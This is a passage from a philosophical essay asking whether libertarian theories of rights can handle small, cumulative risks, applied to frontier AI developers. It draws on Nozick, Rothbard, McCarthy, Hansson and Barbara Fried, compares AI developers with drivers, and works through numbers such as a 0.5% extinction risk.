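On Rabinowitz's reading, Nozick regarded cumulative risk as an inconvenience of life without government. It gives people a reason to set up an authority to make rules, but the rules bind only those who have consented to them. A developer that never consented could continue unless its own risk was serious enough to justify stopping it. Rabinowitz also noticed that Nozick was inconsistent, because he seemed to relax both principles when discussing the correction of past injustices and acquisitions of property by many people that together leave others worse off.

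Rabinowitz considered several arguments that Nozick might have given for the two principles and rejected them all. One is that the anarchist will accept nothing else. Rabinowitz replied that persuading the anarchist is of purely academic interest unless the anarchist's moral theory is correct. Another argument appeals to Nozick's admiration for explanations of the state that use no political ideas. But a utilitarian can explain the state this way too, and Nozick would still reject the explanation because he thinks utilitarianism is false. A third argument is that the principles are simple, but simplicity can only decide between theories that are equally good in other respects.

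The best argument for the independence principle is that it protects liberty. Rabinowitz agreed that it would let people do more of what they want, but pointed out that it would also make them more likely to suffer from what others do. A developer can complain that it would lose freedom because of other companies' choices. The public can make a similar complaint, because people lose safety when the companies' separate choices add up. Nozick's idea that no person is a resource for others doesn't settle which complaint should prevail.

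### The lake and the factories

In the first of Rabinowitz's two cases, two protective associations are on opposite sides of a lake. The wind carries smoke from the factories on one side to the people on the other, endangering their health and frightening them. No single factory emits enough smoke to justify closing it. The downwind association may demand payment for any actual damage, but it can do nothing else to protect its members without the factory owners' consent. In his thesis, Rabinowitz added that the association cannot even charge an owner for the fear, since no single owner caused it.

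Nozick can't say that the association upwind ought to control its members' smoke as if it were a single person responsible for all of it, though most of us would. Each owner acts independently, and the association has only the rights over him that he has given it. People in countries without frontier developers are in much the same position as those downwind.

In the second case, one person owns a group of factories. The factories together pose enough danger to frighten the people nearby, who tell him to reduce it or close down. He then sells each factory to a different buyer. The smoke and the danger are unchanged, but no single owner now does enough to justify interference, so the neighbours have lost their protection. Rabinowitz could not see how Nozick might avoid this result.

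An AI company could try the same thing. Suppose it has ten laboratories that each build their own systems and have an independent 0.5% risk of causing a catastrophe. The company's total risk is 4.9%. Suppose also that only risks above 1% violate people's rights. People may then force the company to cut its risk, so it sells the laboratories to ten buyers who have no agreement with one another. Nobody may now stop any of the ten, although the total risk is still 4.9%.

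Nozick's defenders might deny that one owner's factories or laboratories count as a single act, which would mean the original owner was also within his rights. But then a man would also be within his rights to poison a well one harmless drop at a time. They could also blame the seller. In a note on another subject, Nozick wrote that "responsibility can continue through the choices of others", and this might justify blocking the sale. It would not justify stopping the buyers afterwards, or stopping ten companies that different founders started separately, even if those companies run identical laboratories and pose the same total risk.

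The trick fails if the company's 4.9% risk comes entirely from a shared flaw, because each laboratory still has a risk of 4.9% after the sale, and people may then stop any of the buyers. Laboratories that once belonged to the same company would probably share models and methods, so a real division would be less effective at avoiding intervention than the sale of the factories. For the trick to work, the buyers would also have to be different people. If the company merely gave its shareholders stock in ten new firms, the same people would own all ten laboratories.

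Some libertarians may accept the result. The number of people involved sometimes affects whether anyone has done wrong. A man who calls you a hundred times in a day is harassing you, while a hundred strangers who each call once are not. But the calls are only a nuisance, and it is much harder to accept that a sale could remove people's protection against a 4.9% chance of death.

The independence principle can also discourage companies from becoming safer. Suppose two rivals each have an independent risk of 0.6%, for a total of about 1.2%. They merge, stop racing each other and reduce the total to 1.1%. Everyone is safer, but the merged company is over the 1% limit, so others may use force against it, which they could not do to either company before.

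## Does a small contribution violate anyone's rights?

Claim (2) was that no developer's act violates a right when judged apart from what others independently do. Whether this is true depends on what rights protect people from. A developer whose systems never cause a catastrophe has still exposed everyone to a risk of death, even if it has killed nobody.

Philosophers study this kind of exposure with examples of "pure" risk, meaning risk that causes no harm. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagined a man who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. Smith thought the man had infringed the neighbour's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify what he did, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and the state could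 rightly punish him. Yet the neighbour is unharmed, so it isn't obvious which right the man infringed.

### A right against harm and direct threats

The narrowest answer comes from Murray Rothbard, the anarchist whose arguments prompted Nozick's project. Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, held that the law may forbid only physical invasions of a person's body or property. People may use force in self-defence only once somebody commits an "overt act" that threatens an imminent invasion. On this view, you may shoot a stranger who points a gun at you, but not one who frowns at you from across the street, however frightened you are. Rothbard quoted the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who thought that a risky act justified self-defence only if the person also intended a crime and had gone some way towards committing it.

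On this view, a bystander may presumably stop the man with the revolver because he is pointing a gun at someone. Barnett's wording makes even that doubtful, because the man may hope the chamber is empty.

Rothbard argued that the law can only move risk from one person to another, not reduce it overall. If people must wait for an attack before using force, they face more risk from attackers but less from nervous neighbours who might strike first. He was right to worry about nervous neighbours, but his general claim is false, since a law that makes everyone drive on the same side of the road lowers the risk to almost everybody. Rothbard also thought risk was too subjective to measure or to add up across a society. This objection has some force for AI, where estimates of the danger are subjective, but insurers routinely add up other risks.

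Rothbard applied the same principles to pollution. In his view, smoke that people can see or smell is an invasion in itself, unless the polluter was there before the neighbours. He treated invisible gases as he treated radio waves, as an invasion only if a victim proves beyond reasonable doubt that a particular polluter's gases harmed him. Polluters who act together are each liable for all the damage, while those who act separately are liable only for their own shares, which the victims must prove. Rothbard accepted that most victims of air pollution would "accomplish very little" in court under these rules.

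He also rejected all safety regulation. In his view, a builder whose houses have not collapsed has wronged nobody, so officials may not make him follow a building code. If a house does collapse, the builder must pay the owner for the damage.

This is hard to accept when the harm would come too suddenly for anyone to react. Suppose a man stores unstable explosives in his cellar, a few feet from where his neighbours sleep. He means them no harm and has attacked nobody. The first invasion would be the explosion that kills them. Rothbard could call the storage itself a threat, but he would then have to drop Barnett's requirement of criminal intent and explain how dangerous storage must be to count as a threat.

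His theory also offers little protection to people harmed by the combined pollution of many separate polluters. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this "accumulative harm", in which many people's actions together harm someone although no single action would be enough. Car exhaust is an example. *Rights against Polluters* (Kernohan, 1995) argues that the problem extends well beyond libertarianism, because several leading accounts of what a right is, including those of H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz, cannot justify protecting people from accumulative harm.

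### Crossing a boundary without doing harm

A libertarian can also reach the opposite conclusion. Torpman (2021), in *Libertarianism, Climate Change, and Individual Responsibility*, argued that most people in rich countries violate rights by emitting greenhouse gases, even if no one person's emissions harm anybody. His argument has five steps:

1. **A person can infringe a right without doing harm.** A burglar who enters your house and leaves without your ever noticing has still crossed your boundary.
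2. **Any physical effect of one person's action on another's body or property crosses a boundary, however slight it is.** The gases from one person's car spread through the atmosphere and reach other people, so they cross boundaries.
3. **A boundary crossing infringes a right unless the other person consents.** Torpman thought that anyone who does something implicitly consents to other people doing it to the same extent. Everybody has to emit a little to meet basic needs, so everybody consents to that much. But people who emit only a little have not consented to anyone emitting more.
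4. **An infringement violates a right unless something justifies it.** Torpman considered whether the emissions were unavoidable, averted a catastrophe, had unforeseeable effects, were a form of self-defence or came with compensation. He concluded that none of these justifies emissions beyond basic needs. On compensation, he held that paying afterwards makes amends for a violation but does not make it permissible.
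5. **Emissions beyond basic needs therefore violate rights.** An emitter might escape this by removing as much gas from the atmosphere as he adds, because others would then have less reason to withhold their consent. Most emitters don't do this.

Many libertarians would reject the second step. Rothbard thought that an undetectable effect crosses no relevant boundary, because it doesn't interfere with anyone's use of his property. Torpman replied that a man who molests a sleeping woman has wronged her even if she never notices. Eric Mack, another libertarian, argued that rights must leave people "elbow room" to use what they own, so minor intrusions cross no boundary unless they are malicious or wanton. Torpman's counterexample was a man who accidentally scratches your car while walking his dog. This is less convincing, since a scratch is visible damage and a few molecules of carbon dioxide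 are not. Torpman also replied, more convincingly, that people could give up their excess emissions and still have plenty of room to live.

The third step implies that if everyone emitted more than they needed, everyone would have consented to it, and nobody's emissions would violate rights on these grounds. Torpman acknowledged this, and also accepted that if some people cut their net emissions to zero, everyone else who can do the same must do so. Whether one person's emissions wrong anybody therefore depends on how much other people emit. Claim (1) was meant to protect people from this kind of dependence, so Torpman's argument offers less support for judging each act separately than it seems to.

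### A right against every risk

Unlike Rothbard and Torpman, McCarthy (1997) gave risk itself a central place in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. He defended what he called the Risk Thesis, that each person has a right that others not impose risks of harm on him. The man with the revolver infringes this right whether or not the gun goes off.

McCarthy, like Thomson, thought that someone may infringe a right if enough good comes of it. Otherwise the thesis would forbid most of ordinary life. The good must sufficiently outweigh the burden on the right's holder, and McCarthy measured the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A 10% chance of a harm of ten units is therefore as great a burden as a 1% chance of a harm of a hundred units.

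The greater the risk, therefore, the more good is needed to justify it. A very small risk needs only a little, so the pleasure of a drive may be enough. Speeding usually does too little good to justify its risk, although taking a badly injured person to hospital may justify it. In normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent.

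McCarthy allowed force only against impermissible infringements, and only in proportion to the risk. When your neighbour lights his gas stove, he imposes a small risk on you. In the terms of the three claims, he infringes your right but does not violate it, because imposing that risk is permissible. You therefore may not break in and turn the stove off.

Smith objected that the right not to be put at risk of fire doesn't count for much if, on this view, a man's wish for a slice of toast can justify infringing his neighbour's right. McCarthy suspected that people who dislike the idea of trivial infringements are still influenced by the mistaken belief that rights are absolute. He also thought that we take small risks to many people less seriously than we should.

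Nozick's comparison of a railway with a game of Russian roulette raises a harder problem. In McCarthy's version, a man's Sunday drive gives him the same pleasure as the game and imposes the same risk on others, yet most people would permit the drive and forbid the game. McCarthy suggested that the difference is that the player intends to impose the risk, while the driver only foresees it.

Smith replied with the example of a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers to make him toast if he will play Russian roulette on his neighbour, with a tiny chance of death. The man wants only the toast and may even regret the risk, but a bystander could still use force to stop him. The man has no malice, and McCarthy has no good explanation of the difference.

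### A right against high risks only

On the threshold view, imposing a risk violates a right only if the risk exceeds some level. This view appears to permit making toast and forbid Russian roulette, without implying that making toast infringes a right. Thomson suggested such a view and then rejected it. As McCarthy read her, she thought a theory of rights need not explain why imposing risks is wrong.

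McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, pointed out that a special right against risk does not solve Nozick's difficulty in choosing a cutoff. If we can't decide how risky an act must be before it violates your right not to have your arm broken, we will have the same trouble deciding when it violates a right not to be at risk of a broken arm. McCarthy doubted that we need a cutoff at all, since his sliding scale already treats small risks leniently.

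The threshold view also gives the wrong answer about roulette if the odds are long enough. Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. Smith imagined a man who chooses at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of killing his neighbour is 1 in 600,000. That risk is below the threshold, but the man still seems to violate his neighbour's rights when he pulls the trigger. If we lowered the threshold, adding more revolvers would bring the risk below it again.

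### How risks add up below the threshold

The problem is worse when there are many risks. With a threshold of 1%, people may stop one company that imposes a 5% risk, but not ten independent companies that each impose a 0.5% risk, for a total of 4.9%. Rabinowitz's factory sale had the same result.

Lowering the threshold only increases the number of companies needed to create the same total risk without violating anyone's rights. With a threshold of 0.1%, each of the ten companies would violate rights, but fifty companies that each imposed a risk of exactly 0.1% would not, and their total risk would again be 4.9%. Under the original threshold, 69 companies that each imposed a risk of exactly 1% would give everyone a slightly better than even chance of dying, without any company violating a right.

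McKerlie described two ways risks can build up like this. In "repeated non-offenses", an example he credited to the philosopher David Lewis, one person does a series of risky things to the same victim. Each is below the threshold, but the combined risk is high. A company that releases ten models, each with a 0.5% risk, would be an example. In "conspiracies", the risky acts come from different people. Despite the name, the people need not have planned anything together, so ten independent developers would qualify.

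McKerlie thought rights faced deeper problems than these cases. The cases depend on the assumption that we must test each person's acts separately, and he thought a rights theorist could give this up more easily than the idea that claims belong to individuals. Each person could still complain about the total risk he faces. Rabinowitz, however, considered the focus on separate acts essential to libertarianism. If McKerlie is right, someone can reject claim (1) and still believe in individual rights.

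This change is easier to make for repeated acts than for conspiracies. When one company releases ten models, we can treat the releases as a single course of action and hold the company responsible for all of it. If ten different companies each release one, everyone can still complain about the total risk, but nobody has yet shown which company has to answer the complaint.

McKerlie was more troubled by a single act that spreads a small risk over many people. In McCarthy's adaptation of his example, a man wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance. Suppose the threshold for violating a right lies between these two risks. Then dumping the chemical in the pond violates the neighbour's right, but pouring it into the river violates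 nobody's, even though the river is much more dangerous. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies from the chemical in the river is about 63%.

The problem is more fundamental because under a theory of rights we assess each person's claim separately, and no individual downstream has much to complain about. In McKerlie's original example, the potential victims were farmers who could transfer their farms to one owner, whose rights would then forbid the dumping. This reverses Rabinowitz's factory sale, because combining ownership creates a complaint. McKerlie thought the dumping was objectionable even if the farmers kept their farms separate, and he concluded that theories of rights cannot handle risk satisfactorily.

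McCarthy used the river example to support his view that every risk infringes a right. On that view, pouring the chemical into the river infringes a million rights, and perhaps these combine into a strong reason against it. On the threshold view, there are no infringements to combine. McCarthy admitted that nobody has a complete theory of how rights combine, so he did not treat the example as decisive.

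Extinction would kill everyone, so unlike in the river case, each person's risk is no smaller when there are more people. A smaller catastrophe could be more like the river. If a developer has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people at random, each of the world's eight billion people faces a risk of about 1 in 1.6 million. That is below a threshold of one in a million, although the expected number of deaths is 5,000.

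### Can anyone ignore a very small risk?

Risk managers often use a *de minimis* principle, which lets them ignore sufficiently small risks. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argued that no such principle belongs in a theory of rational choice. Like Nozick, they thought an exact cutoff would be arbitrary. A vague cutoff avoids this objection, but it still has to depend on how many people are at risk, because a tiny chance of death for each person in a huge population can mean many deaths.

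Their main objection is that a risk can be negligible in every small group but far from negligible overall. Suppose a chemical gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of death, and these people live in towns of a thousand. Each town has about a 0.1% chance of a death, which its council might reasonably ignore. Across all ten thousand towns, the expected number of deaths is ten, so someone will almost certainly die. But if every council applies the principle, they will all ignore the risk.

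Decision-makers could apply the principle to the whole population instead. But Lundgren and Stefánsson argued that they would then have to consider all future exposure and other risks, such as new chemicals that companies may introduce later. Nobody has enough information to do this, and the point of ignoring small risks was to make decisions easier. The risk researchers Aven and Seif defended the principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded with the same dilemma in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

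Lundgren and Stefánsson also objected to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose two paints for a playground are alike, except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. Someone who ignores that chance must regard the paints as equally good, but the safer paint is plainly better.

These are objections to a rule for making decisions, which is different from a threshold for rights. A person can believe that a small risk violates nobody's rights and still prefer the safer paint, so the playground example doesn't refute the threshold view. The example of the towns is more serious for a libertarian, who allows force only against those who violate rights. He may care about risks below the threshold and try to persuade people not to impose them, but he has to ignore those risks when deciding whom to stop by force.

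Smith tried to defend the threshold by measuring risk differently. He proposed that people have a right against acts that could harm them without anything abnormal happening. An event is abnormal in his sense if it would need a special explanation, whether or not it is rare. If a toaster starts a fire that kills a neighbour, we ask what went wrong with the wiring and why nobody put the fire out. If a man shoots his neighbour in a game of Russian roulette, we need no such explanation, even if only one of the 100,000 revolvers he chose from was loaded, because the bullet had to be in one of them.

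Spreading this kind of risk over a crowd can't make it disappear. If it would be normal for the chemical in the river to kill somebody, there must be at least one particular person whose death would be normal. The same reasoning seems to apply when the risk comes from several developers. If it would be normal for one of ten companies to cause a catastrophe with its own systems, there must be a particular company for which this would be normal. That company violates rights even if its probability of doing so is low. The argument doesn't help with the chimneys in the valley, where no household's smoke would kill anyone by itself.

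People could disagree in a different way about how Smith's test applies to AI. A developer might compare a catastrophe to the toaster fire, since both would require an explanation of what went wrong, in this case how the safeguards failed. A critic might say that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so a disaster would need no more explanation than a lost game of roulette. Smith also used his measure in decision theory to say which possibilities people may ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, gave three arguments against that use. Someone could accept those arguments and still think that abnormality matters to rights.

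### A developer with a 0.5% risk

Suppose one developer has a 0.5% stand-alone risk of causing a catastrophe that would kill everyone. On Rothbard's view, the developer violates no rights by training or selling its models, because it intends no crime and has not begun an attack. Officials may not require it to test its systems either, just as they may not impose a building code. If one of its systems broke into somebody's computers, the owner could seek damages for that invasion but could not stop the company over what a later system might do.

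Torpman's argument doesn't settle the question, because he explicitly set risk aside. The power stations that supply a data centre emit gases that cross people's boundaries, but an objection to those gases is about pollution, not the risk of catastrophe. To extend his argument to catastrophe, we would have to treat a risk as a boundary crossing even when nothing touches the person at risk. His account of consent would then count against the developer. By driving, people may consent to similar risks from other drivers, but hardly anyone exposes all of humanity to a 0.5% chance of death, so the developer could claim at most the implicit consent of its rivals.

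On McCarthy's view, the developer infringes the rights of every living person, and the remaining question is whether the benefits justify it. If the badness of death is proportional to the years lost, a 0.5% risk of death burdens someone with forty years left as much as the certain loss of about ten weeks of life. A developer might answer that its systems will cure diseases and give most people far more time than that. It would need good evidence, since McCarthy required the good to outweigh the burden by a sufficient margin, though he did not say how large.

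Dividing a company makes little difference on this view. If one company's benefits are too small to justify a 5% risk, and ten companies instead each take a tenth of the risk and provide a tenth of the benefits, none of them is justified either. If all ten build much the same product, the later ones may have an even weaker case, because they add risk but few new benefits.

The threshold view permits the developer's 0.5% risk if the threshold is 1%, but that is a very generous threshold. McCarthy's example of a high risk was 1 in 100,000, and Smith's illustrative threshold was 1 in 500,000. The developer would expose everyone at once to a 1 in 200 chance of death, which is 500 times the first figure and 2,500 times the second. Neither philosopher offered his figure as the correct threshold, but it is hard to think of a reason to set it as high as 1% when the harm is death.

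This makes claim (2) difficult to defend for a small industry. If any catastrophe would come from a single developer's systems, ten developers with a total risk of 5% must include at least one with a stand-alone risk of 0.5% or more. If each of the ten had a stand-alone risk of at most 1 in 100,000, the total could be no more than 0.01%. A total of 1% would require about a thousand developers with a risk of 1 in 100,000 each.

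A defender of claim (2) could accept Rothbard's view or argue that the total risk is very small. The defender could also point to dangers that arise only from many developers' systems together, for example when governments can monitor seven developers but not eight. Each developer then poses no risk by itself, so even McCarthy's right against every risk gives nobody a complaint against any developer judged alone.

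## Would the same reasoning forbid driving?

Drivers, pilots and people who light gas stoves all impose small risks of death on others. Together these activities kill many people, including about 1.2 million a year on the world's roads. If imposing a small risk violates rights, or if others may use force against people whose small risks add up, it seems nobody may drive. Almost nobody believes this, so a defender of AI developers can say that the argument against them must contain a mistake.

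Libertarians have particular reason to worry about this objection. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagined a pollutant that comes from cars, planes, lawnmowers and the making of toasters. Its only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. If people's rights over their bodies are equally strong however small the harm, causing the itch would require as much social good to justify it as taking someone's spare kidney. Respecting such rights would shut down much of the world's economy. Saner (1982), in *Imposed Risk Controversies*, pointed out that if nobody could impose any risk without consent, a pilot would need permission from everyone living below the route. Sobel thought the most plausible way out was to let the strength of a right depend on how serious the infringement is, but libertarians would then lose the strict protection that drew many of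 them to self-ownership.

If the total risk from driving justifies force, it may justify only restricting driving, not banning it. Governments already set speed limits, test drivers and keep drunk people off the road, and few people find this absurd. But anyone who objects to small risks still has to explain why people may drive at all, and say whether that explanation also covers AI developers.

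### A driver and a developer

About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, and the country had roughly 240 million licensed drivers. That is one death a year for about every 6,000 drivers, or 0.00016 expected deaths per driver. This figure overstates the risk drivers impose on others, since many of the dead were drivers who crashed on their own.

A developer with a 0.5% risk of killing everyone causes about 41 million expected deaths, given a world population of 8.2 billion. Spread over five years, this is 8.2 million a year, about 50 billion times the figure for one driver and nearly seven times the number who die on all the world's roads. A carmaker may be a fairer comparison than a single motorist, but even one whose vehicles accounted for a tenth of the world's road deaths would be linked to only 120,000 deaths a year.

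Someone who refuses to add up deaths across different people can look at the risk to each person instead. An average American has about a 1 in 8,700 chance of dying on the road each year, and the average driver adds only about 1 in 2 trillion to that chance. One AI developer exposes the same person to a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, nearly nine times the risk from all the country's drivers together.

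These comparisons depend on the assumed risk of 0.5%. If the developer's risk over five years were instead one in a billion, its expected deaths would equal those of about ten thousand drivers, and the objection would be much stronger.

The cases also differ in other ways:

| | Drivers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | About 240 million in the United States alone | A handful |
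| Reciprocity | Most adults at risk also drive | Almost nobody at risk builds comparable systems |
| Correlation of deaths | Mostly separate accidents | Everyone dies in the same event |
| Compensation | Insurers can pay the injured and the families of the dead | Nobody is left to pay or to be paid |
| Benefits to those at risk | Nearly everyone uses roads or buys goods that travel on them | Possibly very large, but uncertain and uneven |

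Averages describe a danger less well when the deaths are correlated. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gave the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Because there are so many separate accidents, making seat belts compulsory will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year. Hansson noted that extreme events such as nuclear war don't level out in this way. The developer's 41 million expected deaths are also an average, of a 199 in 200 chance that nobody dies and a 1 in 200 chance that everyone does. Extinction would also leave no chance to correct the policy afterwards, as a government can do by tightening traffic laws after a bad year.

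Correlation between deaths does not change any one person's chance of dying, so a theory that considers each person separately needs another reason to care about correlation. One possible reason is that dying along with everyone else is worse for the person who dies, because he also loses his children, his friends and whatever he hoped would outlast him.

Saner tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks by size alone. He proposed that people could stop an activity if their yearly risk of serious harm from it was about 1 in 100,000 or more, but could do nothing about it if the risk was 1 in 10 million or less. For risks of around 1 in a million, he wanted the two sides to compromise. For example, a company that kept explosives near someone's office might have to store them in a concrete box, with the neighbour paying part of the cost.

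A developer with a 0.5% risk over five years would exceed Saner's upper limit a hundredfold, and American roads as a whole exceed it more than tenfold. Saner treated the risks of using a road as part of an agreement between its users and those responsible for it, so he did not count them as imposed. This is plausible for a motorist on a toll road but less so for a child who has to cross a street to get to school. The argument does not help AI developers, because people face the danger from AI wherever they go. Saner's limits, like other thresholds, also allow small risks to accumulate.

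### A pool of normal risks

The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, because they would prefer this to a ban on all such risks. Each person gains the right to endanger others in pursuing his own ends and gives them the same right in exchange. On this view, a driver has no complaint about the ordinary risks he faces from other drivers.

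Nozick thought that paying people for each risk would be fairer than this proposal. A central office might keep records for everyone and settle the balances every few months, so that people who drove a lot would pay those who rarely drove. But working out who had endangered whom, and by how much, would be enormously expensive, so people might accept Fried's pool instead.

Nozick pointed out that the pool is unfair to children who die from risks that adults impose, because these children never receive the benefit that was supposed to make the exchange worthwhile. In his view, it hardly helps that the adults faced the same risks when they were young, or that the children who survive will be able to impose risks on other children.

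Frontier developers would fit badly into such a pool. A 1 in 200 chance of killing everyone is far from a normal risk, and the right to impose it is useless to anyone without billions of dollars to spend on computers. A catastrophe would also kill about two billion children under fifteen. Followers of Nozick face a further difficulty, because they usually require a person's actual consent before anyone crosses his boundary, and Fried described only what people would agree to.

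### Equal risks and equal security

Tort law, which decides when people must pay for injuries they cause, offers a similar defense of driving. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argued that a victim deserves compensation for injuries caused by a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one that is greater than, and different in kind from, the risks he imposes in return. Two pilots flying near each other impose similar risks on each other, so neither can demand compensation for a collision unless the other was negligent. A homeowner can demand compensation if a plane falls on his house, because his house poses no risk to planes.

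The risks of driving are reciprocal among people who drive normally, but a reckless driver endangers others more than they endanger him. Fletcher used the same idea to explain an English case in which a landowner built a reservoir in coal-mining country and the water flooded a neighbour's mine. He thought the result would have been different in textile country, where many people had dams and reservoirs of their own.

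Frontier developers resemble the owner of that reservoir. They may impose reciprocal risks on one another, but the public imposes nothing comparable on them. Fletcher thought the victims of a nonreciprocal risk have a right to compensation for their injuries, but he denied that this gives them a right to stop the activity. He thought society often needs some people to bear more risk than others and offered compensation as a substitute for the security they lose, but no one could be compensated if everyone died.

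Reciprocity also doesn't prevent risks from adding up. Suppose all of humanity lived in a million households, each with a machine that had an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The risks would be reciprocal, but the chance of extinction would be about 63%. Fletcher's test for liability depends only on whether the risks are equal, though he also held that everyone has a right to the greatest security compatible with equal security for others, which would presumably rule out the machines.

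Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejected Fletcher's principle because he found no convincing moral reason for it. He argued that it is overridden by how far each side could have avoided the risk and by who benefits from the activity. Avoidability counts against an AI developer, since it can decide not to train a system but nobody else can avoid the risk. The benefits might count in the developer's favour if they were large and widely shared.

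### Fair systems and controllable risks

Hansson agreed that a strict right against all risk would make society impossible. He also rejected the idea that everyone must actually consent, because people could then veto almost anything. You could stop me driving through your town, and I could stop you heating your house with coal, which would leave us in "a society of stalemates".

Hansson's solution begins with a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person at risk. A pedestrian who never drives may still be better off in a town with ambulances and delivery vans. Hansson's condition is harder to meet than McCarthy's in one respect, because benefits to other people are not enough.

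An AI developer would therefore have to show that its systems benefit each person it endangers, including people who never use them. It would also have to belong to a fair system, but at present companies largely decide how much risk everyone else bears. An international agreement that limited the total risk and shared the benefits might come closer to meeting Hansson's condition.

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, doubted that anyone could tell whether the different risks people impose on each other balance out. He also thought that simple reciprocity could not explain why motorists may endanger pedestrians and cyclists who have no car. He proposed distinguishing risks to freedom from risks to well-being. In his view, people may generally impose risks to freedom, because banning them all would be too restrictive. They need a special reason to impose risks to well-being, since potential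 victims would have too little protection if all such risks were allowed.

A risk to freedom may involve a minor harm or a loss that money can compensate for. Someone reading a borrowed book may drink coffee if they are careful and can afford to replace the book, but not if it is a first edition that the author dedicated to the owner's grandfather, which money can't replace. A risk to freedom may also involve death or serious injury to a single person, if whoever imposes the risk can reliably prevent the harm by taking care. Steigleder put attentive driving and the proper use of a gas stove in this group. A driver who stops paying attention imposes a risk to well-being instead.

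But even careful drivers sometimes kill people. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Steigleder required only that the driver be "sufficiently certain" that no harm will occur, so we still have to decide how much certainty is sufficient. A level of certainty that seems adequate for one driver may lead to many deaths when millions of people drive.

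Steigleder classed any risk that could harm a great many people at once as a risk to well-being, even if the person who imposes it appears to have it under control. A developer therefore can't use its safeguards to argue that an AI system is like a gas stove. It needs one of three special reasons:

- **Consent.** The people at risk have agreed to it, knowing what is involved.
- **More important rights.** In an emergency, the risk protects rights that matter more than the ones it endangers.
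- **Greater risks.** The activity belongs to a practice that prevents greater risks, which people can't prevent without taking some risk. Everyone at risk must end up with better protection overall, and society must help those who suffer harm.

The last reason probably suits AI developers best, because AI might help prevent pandemics or other disasters. But they would have to show that nobody could prevent these disasters more safely. Society also can't help the victims of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

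Steigleder treated car exhaust separately from accidents, because it damages people's health only when it comes from many cars. Each driver helps cause this danger but doesn't impose it alone, and he can't end it by giving up his car. Steigleder concluded that governments have to regulate such dangers as a whole, protecting the victims without restricting drivers more than necessary. For catastrophic risks, he thought people might have to tolerate measures that are somewhat too strict, unless the measures also carry catastrophic risks.

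### Can rights theorists avoid adding up gains and losses?

Many philosophers who reject utilitarianism deny that small benefits to many people can justify a serious harm to one. Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argued that they can't maintain this position once they consider ordinary risks. Her main target was contractualism, especially T. M. Scanlon's version, which holds that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. It compares people's objections to a principle one at a time and doesn't add them together.

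Barbara Fried asked what people know when they decide whether to object. Suppose a city wants to build a stadium that will bring spectators $10 million worth of enjoyment a year. If the builders spend $1 million on safety, four passers-by will probably die during construction. Spending $10 million reduces this to two, and spending $50 billion reduces it to one, but no amount reduces it to zero.

If people know in advance who will die, the victims can object to every version of the project, because their deaths are worse than anyone else's loss of a day's entertainment. The same objection would rule out almost any useful activity. If people instead know only their chances, each will accept a small risk in return for a large enough benefit. When risks and benefits fall roughly equally on everyone, the result will be close to what a utilitarian would choose by adding up gains and losses. Scanlon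 tried to avoid this dilemma by allowing people to do risky things if they take reasonable precautions, since banning all risky activities would be "too confining". But to decide whether $10 million is a reasonable amount to spend on safety, the city has to weigh other people's money and enjoyment against lives.

A follower of Nozick faces the same dilemma. If a right not to be killed covers every risk of death, it forbids almost everything people do. If the right can be overridden when an activity is useful enough, somebody has to compare the gains to some people with the risks to others.

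Some ways of weighing risks don't simply add them up. Hansson imagined a gas leak at a factory. If a repairman goes in at once, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying, for ten expected deaths. Hansson thought a rational person might release the gas, because it would be unfair to impose such a high risk on the repairman. But the decision becomes harder to defend as the number of neighbours grows. With ten million neighbours, the factory would cause about 10,000 deaths to spare one man a 90% risk of dying.

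Barbara Fried accepted that people who face unusually bad prospects from the start may deserve special protection. In an example she took from other philosophers, Amish farmers live under a flight path and bear the risk of falling planes, though they gain almost nothing from air travel. She thought it could be reasonable in some cases to give such people a veto, but that little would get built if every such group had one. AI puts everyone in the world at risk. A subsistence farmer who gains nothing from AI has a stronger complaint than the Amish farmers, because his risk of dying is 1 in 200 and theirs is minuscule.

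Her challenge therefore does little to help a developer with a 0.5% risk, which amounts to 41 million expected deaths. People who refuse to add up expected deaths can still point out that each person faces a substantial risk, and that nobody's complaint depends on how many others share it.

### What if AI saves lives?

A developer's defender can reply that this ignores AI's benefits. AI may cure diseases, prevent accidents and make people richer, and these benefits could reach most of the people it endangers. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would halve this number. If safety measures removed the developer's 0.5% risk but delayed these advances by more than about sixteen months, the expected deaths from the delay would exceed the expected deaths the measures prevented. If AI would prevent only a tenth of all deaths, the delay would have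 to last nearly seven years for this to happen.

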